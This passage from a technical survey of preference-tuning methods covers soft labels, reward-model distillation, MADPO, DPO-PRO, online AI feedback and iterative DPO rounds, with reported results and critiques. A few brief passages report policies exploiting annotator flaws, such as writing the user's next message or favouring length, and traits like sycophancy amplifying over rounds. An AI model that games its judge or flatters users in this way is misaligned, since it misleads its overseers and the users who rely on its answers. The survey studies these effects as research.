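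A developer could use disagreement between annotators to choose training pairs instead of setting target labels. *RA-DPO* (2026) applies DPO to sexism detection and selects training pairs by how well annotators agreed. Its controls, which used equal amounts of data, support an earlier finding that subsets selected by a score rarely do better than random ones. Furuta and colleagues describe their large β as implicitly filtering pairs, so a random-subset control would have been useful in their experiment too.

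### Classification with real disagreement

Several recent studies compare hard and soft labels in classification, where people assign a text or image to a category, rather than in preference tuning. Their models predict labels and don't write responses, so the studies can't show whether better-calibrated predictions lead to better answers. But some of the studies use many human votes per example, which lets researchers check predictions against actual disagreement.

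Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue for soft labels in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They trained small classifiers on top of frozen models, using either all the annotators' votes or only the majority label. Their three datasets covered logical relations between sentences (100 annotators per example), politeness (about seven) and ambiguous images (about 50).

Validation loss began to rise earlier in training with majority labels than with soft labels, which is a sign of overfitting. Soft labels also brought the predictions closer to the annotators' votes. The paper's summary gives the average reduction in KL divergence as 32%, but its results table shows that figure only for the images. The reductions for the two text datasets were 13% and 16%, so the average was about 20%.

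Accuracy at predicting the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence-relations data and stayed about the same on the other two datasets. Soft labels thus mainly improved the model's estimates of how divided people were. A win rate that counts only which response a judge prefers might not reflect that improvement.

*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares exact label probabilities with single sampled labels in a simple case, logistic regression, where a weighted sum of an example's features determines the probability of each label. If there are more examples than features, training on the exact probabilities recovers the true weights, but the best fit to one sampled hard label per example differs from them. When only a few features matter, ordinary gradient descent on the hard labels has an excess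 error at least proportional to the number of features divided by the number of examples. More examples reduce this error, so enough data can compensate for hard labels when all examples share the same weights. The benefit of soft labels in this result depends on exact probabilities, which an AI annotator doesn't provide.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested whether hard labels work better if they change during training. Each run used 8,000 training images with labels from many annotators. On every pass through the data, one method drew a new hard label for each image from that image's recorded votes. As the previous section explained, this has the same expected loss as training on the vote shares.

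With all the votes available, training on redrawn hard labels and training on soft labels gave almost identical results. The average log loss against the annotators' votes was 0.505 with redrawn hard labels and 0.510 with soft labels, compared with 0.728 with majority labels.

The researchers then kept only 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image and tried three ways of varying the hard labels. The hard labels did better than soft ones in all 12 comparisons. None of the differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and with five runs per setting none could have. The consistent direction is still suggestive, especially since the gains were larger where the remaining votes represented the full set poorly. A soft label based on five votes has sampling error, which training repeats on every pass.

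The loss rose steadily as each sampled label was kept for longer. Over 200 passes, it was 0.503 when labels were redrawn on every pass, 0.546 when they were redrawn every 5 passes, 0.605 every 10 and 0.669 every 50. All these labels came from the same votes, so the increase came from reusing individual draws. In preference tuning, a policy usually trains on each pair only a few times, which leaves much less opportunity for this kind of overfitting.

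## Training the policy to match a reward model's scores

A reward model is another source of graded labels. It gives each response a score, and under the Bradley-Terry model the difference between two scores is the log-odds that one response beats the other. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train the policy until its margin equals that difference. This is a form of distillation, or training one model to reproduce another's outputs.

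The method beat DPO and IPO when the researchers added a misleading correlation with length to the preference data, but it made almost no difference on ordinary dialogue data. The reward model also learns from hard labels, so it isn't obvious why its scores should make better targets.

### A squared loss with its own target for each pair

For responses A and B, the loss is

(r(A) − r(B) − βh)²

Suppose the reward model gives the short necklace answer 2.10 and the long one 1.25. The difference of 0.85 corresponds to a 70/30 split. With β at 0.1, the loss is 0.72 at the start of training, when h is 0, and falls to zero at h = 8.5. If h reaches 20, the margin is 2, the loss rises to 1.32 and the gradient pushes h back down. For a 99/1 pair that the reward model scored correctly, the target for h would be 46. IPO's target would be 5 for both pairs.

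A reward model gives each response one score, so for responses a, b and c, the gap between a and c is always the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c. Its targets therefore never conflict, unlike IPO's. Fisch and colleagues point out an odd result of the conflict in IPO. Once the data show that a beat b and b beat c, adding a label that a beat c makes IPO move a and c closer together.

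The loss does not directly use the label, so a developer can include unlabeled pairs. The reward model scores every pair once, before policy training begins, and can be much larger than the policy.

### Where DPO's optimum can put probability

Fisch and colleagues prove that DPO's optima include policies that almost never generate any response in the dataset. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response.

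Training can then widen the gap on each pair separately and without limit, so the probability of every losing response must go to zero. The winners' probabilities only have to stay above zero. A policy that generated the short necklace answer once in a million attempts, never generated the long one, and otherwise generated unjudged responses would satisfy both conditions for any β.

This proof doesn't show that training will reach one of these policies. The paper studies the path of training in a model that picks each word independently of the others. In that model, gradient descent raises each word's score in proportion to how much more often the word appears in the winner than in the loser.

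For example, a model with a vocabulary of four words, all equally likely at first, might be trained to prefer "silver looks good" to "silver looks dull". Training raises the score of "good", lowers the score of "dull" and doesn't change the other two. By the time h reaches 6, the probability of "silver looks good" has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2%, and the model writes "good good good" 75% of the time. Razin and colleagues found a similar shift in probability in real language models.

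Distillation gives h a finite target, so the losing response keeps some probability. Fisch and colleagues also prove that minimizing the distillation loss gives the policy that reinforcement learning from human feedback aims for, provided the reward model is correct and the pairs cover every possible response. With full coverage, minimizing the loss fixes the ratio between any two responses' probabilities, and these ratios determine the whole policy because the probabilities must add up to one.

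The guarantee fails on a real dataset, which covers very little. Like IPO, distillation controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two necklace answers. A policy could have zero loss even if it wrote one or the other only once in a million attempts, as long as that ratio was right.

In the four-word example, a target of 0.85 for h would stop training with the winner's probability at 2.1%, slightly above its starting point. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 would raise the target to 8.5 for the same reward difference and leave the winner's probability below 0.02%. Distillation therefore removes the infinite gap but doesn't by itself keep probability on the judged responses. Scoring many more unlabelled pairs would help, but Fisch and colleagues reused the preference pairs in their experiments.

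### Hedging across several reward models

A single reward model can be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version that uses several. For each reward model, they calculate how much the policy's average score exceeds the reference model's. They then train the policy to maximise the smallest of these improvements, minus the usual KL penalty.

They state that the best policy under this objective is always one that training on a single reward model would produce, specifically the one closest to the reference model. This isn't true for a handful of separate reward models. Suppose one reward model scores answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, another does the reverse, and the reference model writes each answer half the time. Any change lowers the policy's score under one of the two reward models, so the best pessimistic policy is the reference model, which training on either reward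 model alone would not produce. The proof swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which is valid if the set of reward models also includes every weighted average of its members.

The loss they use in practice is

(smallest distillation loss across the reward models) + γ × KL(π₀‖π)

On each batch, the policy trains towards whichever reward model it already matches best. The KL term averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. It is large when the policy gives little probability to text the reference model is likely to generate, so it provides some of the restraint missing from the distillation loss. In the researchers' tests, adding the KL term made the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fall less.

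In a simplified analysis, adding the same term to plain DPO gives h a finite target that is the same for every pair, as in IPO.

### Preference data with a length bias

For their main experiment, Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on the TL;DR summarisation data and used it to relabel every pair. The oracle replaced human judges in both the training labels and the final evaluation. It preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens.

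The researchers selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. In the 20% set, a model could easily learn that shorter summaries are better, although the oracle tends to prefer longer ones.

They started every policy and reward model from PaLM 2-XS and trained each policy for 10,000 steps in batches of 16, about five passes through the data. They tried seven values of β between 0.01 and 100 for DPO and seven settings for IPO, and used validation data to select models. The baselines were therefore well tuned, so any advantage for distillation is unlikely to come from training DPO for too long.

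| Share of pairs won by the longer summary | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | All distillation methods significantly beat DPO and IPO; the ensemble of reward models generally did best |
| Above 60% | Distillation from one reward model did best and significantly beat DPO and IPO |

The paper claims no significant advantage at 60%, the setting closest to the oracle's own rate of 61%. Plain DPO with an added KL term did not outperform the distillation methods, so the reward model's scores seem to matter more than the KL term.

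The researchers built the ensemble around the bias they were testing, an advantage that a developer wouldn't always have. They trained its five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. When the policy's data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched the scores of reward models trained on data that favoured long ones. An ensemble made from saved versions of a single reward model brought no gain.

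On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers introduced no bias, the gain almost disappeared. Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the answers:

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| One reward model against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| Ensemble against the starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| One reward model against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |
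| Ensemble against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

Distillation from one reward model tied exactly with DPO. The ensemble's lead of 2.8 points is small and was reported without error bars.

### Why scores learned from hard labels might be better targets

A reward model normally trains with the same logistic loss as DPO, so with one label per pair, the score difference that minimizes this loss is also infinite. Distillation would then give the policy an infinite target.

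Azar and colleagues argue that reward models underfit in practice. Regularisation, meaning any restriction that stops a model from fitting its data too closely, keeps the scores finite, so the policy never receives the extreme values that the labels imply. Fisch and colleagues similarly argue that any reward model that outputs real numbers has finite differences between its scores.

However, the explanation works only if the score differences are reasonably small, not just finite. A DPO policy's margins are also finite whenever training stops, and with β at 0.1, a score difference of 10 sets a target of 100 for h.

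Evidence on the size of these score margins is mixed. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on majority labels gave predictions equivalent to a margin of only about 1.3 on pairs where annotators largely agreed. But their predictions were similar on contested pairs, so their scores would be moderate targets that don't distinguish close preferences from clear ones.

Rho's experiments suggest that reward models can also be very overconfident. Rho trained one on TL;DR pairs and, for a stress test, built a dataset in which 30% of the pairs had a score difference above 7. A difference that large implies a probability of over 99.9%, but the labellers' confidence ratings were spread almost evenly from low to high. With β at 0.1, it would also set a target above 70 for h, roughly the value that Agarwal and colleagues' DPO policy reached. Underfitting therefore depends on how a developer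 trains the reward model.

The main experiment by Fisch and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of underfitting either. They trained their reward models for 3,000 steps in batches of 64, more than six passes through 30,000 hard labels, and don't report how large the score differences became. IPO also has a finite target, yet distillation beat it on the biased data, so a finite target can't fully explain distillation's advantage.

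Training the reward model separately has other advantages. A reward model is meant to predict verdicts, so a developer can test it on new pairs and stop training when its predictions get worse. Chen and colleagues found that this check is unreliable for a DPO policy. Fisch and colleagues also cite earlier findings that separate reward models predict preferences on new pairs more accurately than the rewards implied by DPO policies.

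In the oracle experiment, one scoring model produced all the labels, so they reflected a consistent set of scores without differences in taste between annotators. This made it easier for the reward model to learn across pairs, which may explain why the gains were larger than on Anthropic's human judgements, although the tests also differed in the introduced length bias.

### Using the scores to weight or soften labels

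Rho's MADPO uses the reward model without making its scores direct targets. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

w = σ(cs) / σ(s)

where s is the score of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. The factor c is above 1 for close pairs, falls to 1 at a chosen threshold and is below 1 for clear pairs.

Suppose c is 4 for the necklace pair and the reward model favours the short answer by 0.85. Labels for the short answer get a weight of 1.38, and labels for the long answer get 0.11. With very many labels split 70/30, these weights would move the best margin from 0.85 to 3.4, which implies a 97% probability that the short answer is preferred. MADPO is designed to exaggerate close preferences in this way, while geometric DPO gives close pairs less influence.

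Rho's proof of a finite target averages over possible labels in this way. When a pair has only one stored label, the weight changes how strongly the pair affects the policy, but the loss still falls as the margin grows, so MADPO has the same infinite optimum as DPO.

The method also restrains clear preferences only slightly. When the score difference is 7, the equations in Rho's proof put the averaged target between 6.3 and 7, however small c is. An ablation, which switches off one part of a method at a time, fits this calculation. Wins minus losses against the untrained Qwen2.5 model were:

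- **DPO:** 42 to 45 percentage points
- **MADPO with only the change to clear pairs:** 48 to 52 points
- **MADPO with only the change to close pairs:** 80 to 83 points

Most of the improvement came from the close pairs. Part of it may come from nearly ignoring labels that the reward model disagrees with, since those labels lose much more weight than the others gain. MADPO beat β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch, by only 2 to 11 points. Rho acknowledges that results from one model family and one task may not generalise.

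The score difference can also supply the soft label for DPO-PRO, by Kim and colleagues. DPO-PRO trains against the worst preference probability near that label, which is a form of distributionally robust optimisation. The parameter ρ sets how far the label could be wrong. When ρ is 0.05, a score difference of 7 gives a target margin of about 4.9, so DPO-PRO can correct an overconfident reward model much more than MADPO does. With hard labels, DPO-PRO is identical to DPO, so it needs graded scores to make a difference.

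Kim and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. A reward model supplied the soft labels, and the researchers moved each one towards its opposite, as if someone had flipped 30% or 60% of the verdicts. DrDPO, an earlier robust method, also guards against changes in the prompts and responses. The table gives win rates in per cent according to the reward model, then according to GPT-4o mini:

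| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| DrDPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 / 41.7 | 27.7 / 33.3 | 23.2 / 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

The researchers write that DPO-PRO beats both baselines on the reward-model measures at every noise level, but in their table both baselines score higher when 30% of labels are flipped. DPO-PRO leads on both measures only when 60% are flipped. At that level, a true preference of 0.95 becomes a label of 0.41, so the labels favour the worse response and a method that learns less from them has an advantage.

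In a second task, a Llama 3 model wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls in a maternal health programme. ChatGPT-4o mini judged each training pair ten times to produce the soft labels. With no added noise, DPO's win rate was 55.0% and DPO-PRO's was 35.3%. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Worse labels shouldn't nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so much of that increase is probably due to chance variation between runs.

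## New responses judged by an annotator during training

Finite targets, softer labels and reward model scores change what a policy learns from a fixed set of responses, but they add no judgements on the new responses the policy writes as it changes. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a second language model to compare the policy's own responses at every training step. People strongly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on fixed data, although the two kinds of training also used different annotators.

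### One step of the loop

Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a prompt from the dataset and ignore its stored responses.
2. Have the current policy write two responses.
3. Ask the annotator which one is better.
4. Take one gradient step on the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss, with the annotator's choice as the winner.

The next step starts with a new pair from the updated policy.

Guo and colleagues averaged the annotator's probabilities over both orders of each pair, as Furuta and colleagues did. That average could have served as a soft label, but the losses used only which response won. Hard labels are still common in this kind of training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which studies online DPO, prompts its annotator to output only 0 or 1.

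The policy's parameters affect both the responses it writes and the loss on them. Guo and colleagues treat the responses and the annotator's verdict as fixed and differentiate only the loss. Each update is therefore an ordinary DPO, IPO or SLiC step on a newly generated pair, and the method needs none of the additional components of reinforcement learning.

### Results with PaLM 2

The policy was PaLM 2-XS after supervised fine-tuning, and the annotator was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The prompts came from the TL;DR summarisation data and from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. For comparison, the researchers trained offline versions on the human-labelled pairs in those datasets. All runs used batches of 128.

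On TL;DR, each policy's win rate during training was how often Gemini Pro, another Google model, preferred its summaries to the starting model's. Offline and online DPO both improved at first, but offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply around step 3,500. Online DPO overtook it after step 4,000 and kept improving over a run of about 12,000 steps. The curves looked similar with PaLM 2-L as the judge.

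By step 3,500, offline DPO had processed 448,000 pairs, nearly five passes through a dataset of about 92,000. Repeated use of the same labels could therefore explain this decline, but not the decline in the Pythia runs of Rafailov and colleagues, which began during the first pass.

Guo and colleagues chose the best saved version of each policy for the human evaluation, so the late collapse of offline DPO can't explain the result. Three raters scored each response from 1 to 5 and picked the best response.

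| Task and loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Mean quality, online / offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 / 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 / 3.23 |
| Helpful dialogue, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| Harmless dialogue, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 / 3.57 |

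The percentages for summaries could have come from as few as 91, 54 and 63 comparisons, but the leads are large enough to be convincing even with samples that small.

The choice of loss mattered much less with new responses. At the settings used, IPO's target for h was 0.5, SLiC's loss kept falling until h reached 500, and DPO had no finite target on a single verdict. The offline policies' mean scores on summaries ranged from 2.93 to 3.46, while the online policies' scores all fell between 3.84 and 3.95. A finite target seems to add little when the responses are new, at least in runs where researchers can pick the best saved version.

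Raters also compared summaries from four methods at once. They preferred those from online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, reinforcement learning with human labels (RLHF) 6%, and reinforcement learning with AI labels (RLAIF) 3%. The rest were ties.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from the new responses, because offline DPO learned from human labels and online DPO learned from PaLM 2-L's labels. Guo and colleagues report no DPO run on the fixed pairs with PaLM 2-L's labels, which would have separated the two effects. The controlled tests in the next section do separate them.

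Another experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that fresh responses alone are not enough. They ran online DPO with the reward model from their RLAIF run as the annotator. The resulting policy beat RLAIF but won fewer than 30% of its comparisons with the policy whose responses PaLM 2-L had judged directly. Both policies trained on their own new responses, so the difference came from the judge. Guo and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in advance may become less accurate as the policy's responses grow less like those the reward model was trained on.

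*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* argues that the apparent gains from AI feedback come almost entirely from using a weaker model to write the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning than to give the feedback. PaLM 2-L, the annotator for online DPO, was far stronger than the policy it judged, so some of online DPO's advantage may be knowledge that better demonstrations could have supplied more simply.

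### Why a hard label does less damage on a new pair

Each time training returns to a pair with a stored label, the label pushes the margin in the same direction. Online training uses each of the annotator's judgments for only one update. Prompts repeat, but the policy rarely writes exactly the same long response twice.

Similar pairs can also receive conflicting labels. The policy might write many slightly different pairs of short and long answers to the necklace question. If the annotator chooses the short answer in 70% of these pairs, the hard labels have the same average effect as a soft label of 0.7.

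This depends on the verdicts varying. PaLM 2-L's averaged probabilities for a given pair are the same each time, so rounding them always gives the same winner. If it slightly preferred every short necklace answer to every long one, all the hard labels would favour short answers and the margin would have no finite optimum. Having a different person judge each pair would introduce real disagreement, but a single language model gives conflicting verdicts only when other differences between the responses change its choice.

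Even with unanimous verdicts, sampling slows the growth of h. Suppose a policy can write only two responses, A and B, and the reference model writes them equally often. The annotator's choice can change the policy only when a pair contains one of each. That happens in half of pairs at the start, 9% when h reaches 3, 1.3% at 5, and about one in 2,500 at 8.5. An offline dataset keeps pairing A with B, however rarely the policy would now write B. With β at 0.1 and plain gradient descent, each tenfold increase in steps eventually adds about 23 to h offline but only about 2 online.

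Judging new responses during training can also correct responses that gain probability by accident. When Razin and colleagues trained a small model offline to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. An online policy would soon write "Yes", and the annotator could judge it worse than "No". Rare mistakes get less correction because they appear in fewer pairs. If the policy writes a bad response 10% of the time, 18% of pairs compare that response with a different one. If it writes the bad response 1% of the time, only about 2% of pairs do.

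New responses also preserve a restraint on the policy that the DPO loss loses early in offline training. This restraint comes from the loss's squared term, which Tang and colleagues showed works like a KL penalty when the responses come from the current policy.

### Training in rounds

Judging every pair during training is expensive. Guo and colleagues saw changes in the policy's behaviour after about 2,000 steps, which required 256,000 judged pairs. In a cheaper method, the developer samples a large batch of responses, has the annotator label them, trains on the batch, and repeats the process with the new policy.

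Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) describe one such procedure in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. In each round, the current model wrote six answers to every prompt, and the researchers arranged them into three pairs. They kept the 15% of pairs on which the annotator was most confident and trained the model on them with DPO for two or four passes, depending on the task. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy after one round was 36% with the selected pairs and 32% with all pairs.

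Each round is a short offline run. Training reuses the labels while the policy moves away from the model that wrote the responses. Longer rounds take less work but lose more of the protection of new responses against overfitting.

The developer also has to choose a reference model for each round. Suppose a dataset accurately recorded the necklace preference as 70/30 and each round of DPO reached its optimum. With β at 0.1, h would be 8.5 after the first round. If every round used the original reference model, h would stay at 8.5. If each round used the latest policy as its reference, h would restart from zero, and each round would move the policy another 8.5 from the original model. Despite the accurate labels, after three rounds the policy's odds of writing the short answer rather than the long one would be about 110 billion times the original model's.

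Researchers use both approaches. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) cite methods that update the reference model during training, use earlier policies, or take a moving average of them. They note that TRL, Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library, supports this kind of iterative training. Ye and colleagues also used Hugging Face software in their DPO rounds to train open models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

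### When repeated rounds settle, concentrate or cycle

Chen, He and colleagues calculate what happens when the process continues for many rounds. They mainly study IPO and assume that the preference probabilities are known and that every round reaches its exact optimum. A share λ of the responses is sampled from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. The reference model is a mixture that ranges from the original model at α = 0 to the latest policy at α = 1. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so the results below are converted.

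With two responses and a 70/30 preference, IPO's target margin is 0.2. At β = 0.1, each round adds 2 to the reference model's log-odds for the preferred response. If the original model writes both responses equally often and remains the reference, the policy's log-odds settle at 2, so it writes the preferred response 88% of the time. With α at 0.5, each round also carries over half of the policy's previous log-odds, which settle at 4, so it writes the preferred response 98% of the time. With α at 1, the log-odds grow by 2 every round, and the policy ends up writing only the preferred response.

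The same thing happens with any number of responses if people's preferences form a consistent ranking and are stronger between responses that are further apart in it. If the latest policy is always the reference, all the probability eventually goes to the top response. With an older reference model, the other responses keep some probability, but the policy still becomes more concentrated as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows.

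Sampling from the current policy can further concentrate it on a few responses because it changes which responses are compared. IPO rewards a response for its average chance of winning. When most candidates are poor, every good response beats nearly all of them, so the good responses have similar averages. Once the policy mostly writes good responses, they are mostly compared with one another, and their averages differ more. This helps the policy find the best response but reduces the variety of its answers.

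If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose 70% of people prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c, and 70% prefer c to a. If the reference model stays fixed at the original and all responses come from the current policy, an even mix of the three responses is unstable when β is below about 0.115. The policy then drifts from mostly writing one response to mostly writing another. Drawing half the responses from a fixed source that supplies all three equally lowers the threshold to about 0.058. If the reference model is always the latest policy, the policy oscillates at every β.

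These results assume much larger updates than the single gradient steps used by Guo and colleagues, who also set β to 1 for IPO. The results apply more directly to training in long rounds with a small β.

Chen, He and colleagues tested the theory on preference probabilities built from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset, which has four responses to each prompt. They found 4,924 cases with a consistent ranking and 118 with a cycle, then ran the equations for 3,000 rounds. Making the reference follow the policy more closely, or weakening the constraint that keeps the policy near it, produced stronger oscillations in the cyclic cases and more concentrated policies in the consistent ones. They compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen rating category, which can itself create cycles, and they trained no language model. The test confirms that the equations behave this way on realistic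 numbers, but it doesn't measure how often trained policies do.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives a more favourable result for a loop that refits to all the pairs collected so far after each new comparison and always uses the original reference model. The total expected loss from ranking the wrong response first stays bounded, however many rounds the loop runs. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the learner can represent the true rewards, that every fit is exact, and that the best response leads the others by at least a fixed amount.

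Under the same assumptions, Kang proves that the error from a fixed dataset falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The theory therefore doesn't explain why new responses would be better than old ones. It also covers only the response with the highest estimated reward, while overfitting concerns everything the policy might write.

### Longer answers and other effects of the annotator

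New responses can't correct a bias that the annotator applies consistently. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, online DPO produced significantly longer responses than the other methods, and both people and language models often favour longer ones. Length doesn't explain the whole improvement, because human raters still scored online DPO higher than the other methods among summaries of similar length.

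The policy closely follows the annotator's preferences, so changing the annotator's instructions changes the policy's answers. With the usual instructions, helpful answers averaged about 120 tokens. When the researchers asked the annotator to favour "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short" answers, the average fell to about 90 and 40 tokens respectively. Quality scores from human raters also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26. The starting model scored 3.19. An unintended preference for long answers in the annotator could affect the policy just as strongly.

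In early dialogue runs, the policy also tended to continue the conversation by writing the user's next message, with lines such as "Human: That's very helpful, thank you!" Guo and colleagues hadn't expected this, and the annotator had apparently rewarded it. They stopped it by adding a sentence to the annotator's prompt saying that such responses should count as unhelpful. The training loop exposed this flaw in the annotator by producing many examples of it, but someone still had to notice them and change the prompt.

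PaLM 2-L agreed with human preferences on 69% to 73% of pairs across the three tasks. To find out how much a weaker annotator would matter, the researchers repeated the summarisation experiment with smaller PaLM 2 models as judges. The table shows how often Gemini Pro preferred online DPO's summaries:

| Annotator | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
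|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

With either of the smaller annotators, online DPO did worse than offline DPO trained on human labels. Human raters saw a smaller difference, scoring the policy trained with PaLM 2-XS at 3.41 and offline DPO at 3.46. In a separate test on helpful dialogue, PaLM 2-XS judged responses from the larger PaLM 2-S, and the resulting policy beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time. A weak annotator can still help, but new responses don't reliably make up for less accurate labels.

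### Unreliable verdicts over several rounds

Random annotator mistakes partly cancel out when the policy keeps producing new pairs. If an annotator chooses the right maths answer 60% of the time and its errors are random, the average update still favours correct answers. But if an annotator always misses the same kind of algebra mistake, more rounds of training will reinforce that mistake.

Ye and colleagues had small models supervise larger ones. A small model wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and another version of the small model compared the larger model's answers in each round of DPO. The tasks were grade-school maths, database queries and following instructions safely. Supervised fine-tuning worked fairly well, and the larger models did better than the small models that had written their training examples. Further rounds of DPO added little and sometimes made the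 models worse.

On the maths problems, DPO improved the model when an error-free judge compared the answers, and smaller values of β worked better. With the unreliable judge, small values made the model worse, and only a narrow range of larger values helped. Ye and colleagues conclude that a large β limits the damage from wrong verdicts but also prevents the larger changes needed to correct mistakes learned from the demonstrations.

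Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a model on each. Each model then writes new answers for the half it hasn't seen, and the annotator compares these with the existing demonstrations. Each round replaces at most 15% of the demonstrations, using the new answers the annotator is most confident in. The method then fine-tunes the original pretrained model on the revised set, so a model's errors carry over to the next round only through the demonstrations.

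Label refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size, although its gains over the initial fine-tuned model were under 10 percentage points. The unreliable comparisons still contributed useful information, since replacing demonstrations without consulting the annotator lowered performance on every task.

A study with people gave similar results. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and at most a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds, label refinement kept improving a 70-billion-parameter model, while DPO improved slowly with a large β or levelled off with a small one. The test of the two methods is imperfect because the researchers collected DPO's comparisons with β at 0.1 and reused them for the other values, so the policies trained with those other values weren't learning from their own responses.

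Label refinement also has an advantage when the demonstrations are poor because, unlike DPO, it can repair them. Ye and colleagues find label refinement unnecessary when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are reliable, since DPO then works well. The results therefore give reason for caution on tasks that annotators can't judge accurately. They don't show how DPO's rounds would compare with reinforcement learning under the same verdicts.

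### Do small tendencies grow from round to round?

If each model learns from its predecessor's responses, a slight tendency could strengthen with every round. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that this rarely happens with supervised fine-tuning but happens easily with one form of repeated DPO.

Researchers gave a model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or a mystical and emotional tone, and then trained each new model on text from the previous one. GPT-4o mini scored the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait. In supervised fine-tuning, most traits stayed level or faded. Only 12 of 270 runs that trained on free-form documents showed amplification. The few cases in ordinary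 chat training did not recur when the researchers retrained the first model with the trait using a new random seed.

For DPO, Roe and colleagues used no annotator. They always labelled the newest model's response as the winner and the initial model's as the loser. In the continual version, each round started from the latest model and also used it as the reference. Superstitious optimism and the mystical tone increased across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. A language-model judge usually still rated the responses as coherent, although in an example of the mystical trait the sentences became very short by the fourth round.

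When each round started again from the initial model, the amplification mostly disappeared. It returned only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second round. Restarting changes both the policy's starting weights and the reference model, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The result fits the calculation by Chen, He and colleagues, in which each round's preference adds to the previous round's if the reference model always follows the policy.

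The verdicts in this experiment were unanimous by design, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real annotator would amplify a trait. An annotator that disliked the mystical answers would have marked them down. The risk of amplification is greater for traits that annotators reward. Roe and colleagues suggest sycophancy is a likely case, because users may prefer a model that agrees with them, but it wasn't one of the four traits they tested with DPO.

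## Fresh and fixed responses compared from the same preference data

In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the online policies learned from new responses, but also from a different annotator than the offline policies did. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separated the two effects. Both policies could learn the annotator's preferences only from the same set of preference pairs, and the policy that trained on its own responses still did better. Researchers disagree about why.

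### Two routes from one dataset

Tang and colleagues replaced human judges with a "golden" preference model of 11 billion parameters, much as Gao and colleagues had done with a gold reward model. A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that the first response is better. The researchers trained the golden model on human judgments, used it to relabel every pair in the dataset, and from then on treated its outputs as the truth.

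The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. For the online policy, the researchers first trained a smaller preference model, the proxy, on the same pairs. The policy then trained in the online loop that Guo and colleagues used, with the same IPO loss and the proxy as annotator. The proxy and both policies had 770 million parameters, and both policies started from the same fine-tuned model. With β at its usual setting of 0.1, the target for h was 5. (The formula in the main text puts the target at β/2, but the appendix gives 1/(2β), which also fits the researchers' description of β.)

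During training, a proxy that had learned from the old pairs estimated the quality of the online policy's new responses, and the golden model never evaluated them. In most reinforcement learning, by contrast, trying an action reveals its true reward, so new experience brings new information.

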